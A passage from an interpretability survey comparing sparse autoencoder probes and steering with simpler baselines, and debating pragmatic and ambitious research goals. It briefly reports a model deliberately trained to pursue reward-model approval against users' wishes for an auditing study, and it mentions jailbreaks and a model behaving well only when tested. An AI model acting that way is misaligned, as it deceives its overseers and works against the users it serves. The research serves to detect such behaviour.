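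With up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve average performance when there were few examples or one class was rare. Ordinary logistic regression did better than an SAE probe when some training labels were wrong or when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

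A latent's label can mislead. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it responds mainly to the English words. Someone who read only the label would have expected it to work in both languages.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues initially saw something similar. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used the last token, but on 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers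 found a stronger baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) chose a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes for Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts, some of them disguised by jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

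The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on those prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. Compared with a probe on the original activity, these scored 0.0018 lower on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar kinds, a drop about 27 times as large. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. A coverage score measured on familiar text would probably not reveal such a loss.

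### Steering a model toward a concept

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. To steer with a latent, they added its direction to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

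The competing methods included prompting and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weight matrices. Difference-in-means takes the average activity on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
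|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Many of the SAE's problems with detection came from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept to choose the latent, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The mismatch is clearer for the linear probe, which has nearly the best detection score in the table and the worst steering score. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept may therefore be poor for making the model talk about it.

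Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark underrated SAEs. They labeled latents in Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. They gave each latent the tag that best matched the posts on which it was often active. They kept the best matches, up to 50 per forum, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, the average steering score reached the LoRA score from the original benchmark, though prompting still did better.

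The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their new topics. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, which seem to have been harder, since prompting scored lower on them than on the new topics. Still, the latents came close to prompting at getting the topic into the answer, and this remained largely true when the researchers chose latents only by what they respond to, ignoring their effect on the output. A good description of when a latent is active can therefore help predict how it affects the output.

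It is less clear whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found some correlation, strongest for JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference.

Reconstruction quality has almost no direct influence on these steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen set one latent's strength to a chosen value α and add the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so the new activity is

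x + (α − f)d

where x is the original activity, f the latent's original strength and d its direction. The rest of the dictionary cancels out. An SAE that explained 20% of the variance would steer exactly as well as one that explained 95% if both contained the same latent with the same strength. SAE probes don't use the reconstruction either, only the strengths of the latents they select. These tests measure whether a few latents are good, whereas loss recovered and explained variance measure what the whole dictionary adds up to.

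### Finding something unexpected

Most of the clear successes involve finding things nobody had specified in advance. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the probes, so the linear probe's excellent result is partly due to the SAE.

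Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human- and AI-written text, where the AI text was more likely to end with a period. A latent for ungrammatical sentences also led them to errors in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the majority more often than logistic regression did. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

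In both cases, the researchers later found that logistic regression could reveal the same flaws. They either ran the classifier on other text and looked at what activated it most, or inspected the sentences where it disagreed with the labels. The SAE's remaining advantage is convenience, since its latents already have descriptions and it can separate patterns that a single classifier combines.

The best-known test of whether people can find a planted flaw is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models (the systems that grade answers during training) would rate highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it, using SAE latents, searches of the training data and tests of the model's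 behavior. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed to find it.

This is good evidence that latents can contribute to a real investigation. It doesn't show how much they contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data, which the fourth team lacked. A cleaner test would give two groups the same access to the model and data, but give the latents to only one of them.

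In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the mixed record. A list of described latents gives a starting point to someone who doesn't know what to look for and so can't collect examples. Someone who already knows the concept can instead collect examples and train a probe, or write a prompt.

This fits most of the results above, with some exceptions. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labeled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such successes somewhat niche, because the concept is simple and an SAE probably captures it easily.

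### What success and failure reveal about an explanation

A failure at a task may mean that the explanation is missing something. The probes on reconstructed activity are good evidence of this, because the reconstruction had lost some of the information in the original activity. The failure of probes that use a few latents is harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The SAE might lack some of the relevant concepts or represent them badly. It might also represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones, and then nothing would make a sparse probe favor the relevant ones. Or "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would fail.

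The task may also not require an explanation. When a linear probe has an AUC of 0.999, no dictionary can improve on it much. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. In that case, their results would be weak evidence about how well SAEs explain the model, but still a good reason to use ordinary probes.

A success can mislead in the opposite direction, because one good latent may be enough to produce it. Suppose a dictionary has usable latents for 60% of a model's concepts, and each task needs one concept. A single task then succeeds 60% of the time, and either result is weak evidence about the other concepts. Ten tasks chosen at random would produce between four and eight successes about 90% of the time, so they would still give only a rough estimate of the dictionary's coverage. Researchers also rarely choose tasks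 at random, and those who want a demonstration tend to choose concepts for which they have found a good latent. A collection of 113 varied datasets is more informative, if the baselines do not already solve most of them.

Successful edits are also weak evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues trained partly frozen SAEs that worked about as well for editing as ordinary ones. Ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks also often damages other tasks about as much as the task itself.

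### The pragmatic and ambitious views

Researchers disagree about how much these practical results should count. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations in the field.

The pragmatic view grew partly out of the DeepMind results. Smith and colleagues, whose team includes Neel Nanda, reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They worried about how hard it was to find convincing cases in which SAEs beat the baselines, though they considered no single negative result decisive. The team moved away from basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among several. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues extended this reasoning to the whole field. They recommend starting from a problem that matters for safety, measuring progress on concrete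 tasks that stand in for it, and using the simplest method that works.

On this view, a coverage score is useful only if it predicts success at such tasks. The evidence from SAEBench suggests spending less effort on small gains in reconstruction. Smith and colleagues recommend studying the defects that make SAEs fail, such as absorption, and would accept a somewhat worse dictionary if it took much less compute to train.

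Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares such understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. Seeing the internals matters most when different internal causes would produce the same behavior, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being tested. He also thinks the field is making measurable progress by finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests of faithfulness.

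For people with this goal, coverage is part of the goal itself, and the unexplained remainder is the problem to work on. They therefore need scores that stay informative near full coverage, such as compute-equivalent loss or ablations chosen to do damage, rather than loss recovered. Success at a practical task also doesn't show that they have explained the model, since the probe that detects harmful intent almost perfectly does not explain how the model recognizes it.

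*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has one true set of parts, as some ambitious work assumes. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues propose judging a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different purposes to favor different divisions. This standard is close to the pragmatic view but more demanding than scoring best on a benchmark, which a probe can do without supporting any causal understanding.

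The two camps' requirements overlap when the goal is to show that something is absent. A good probe may be enough to detect one known kind of deception. Ruling out every mechanism for deception is also a practical goal, but doing so by examining the model's internals requires high coverage.
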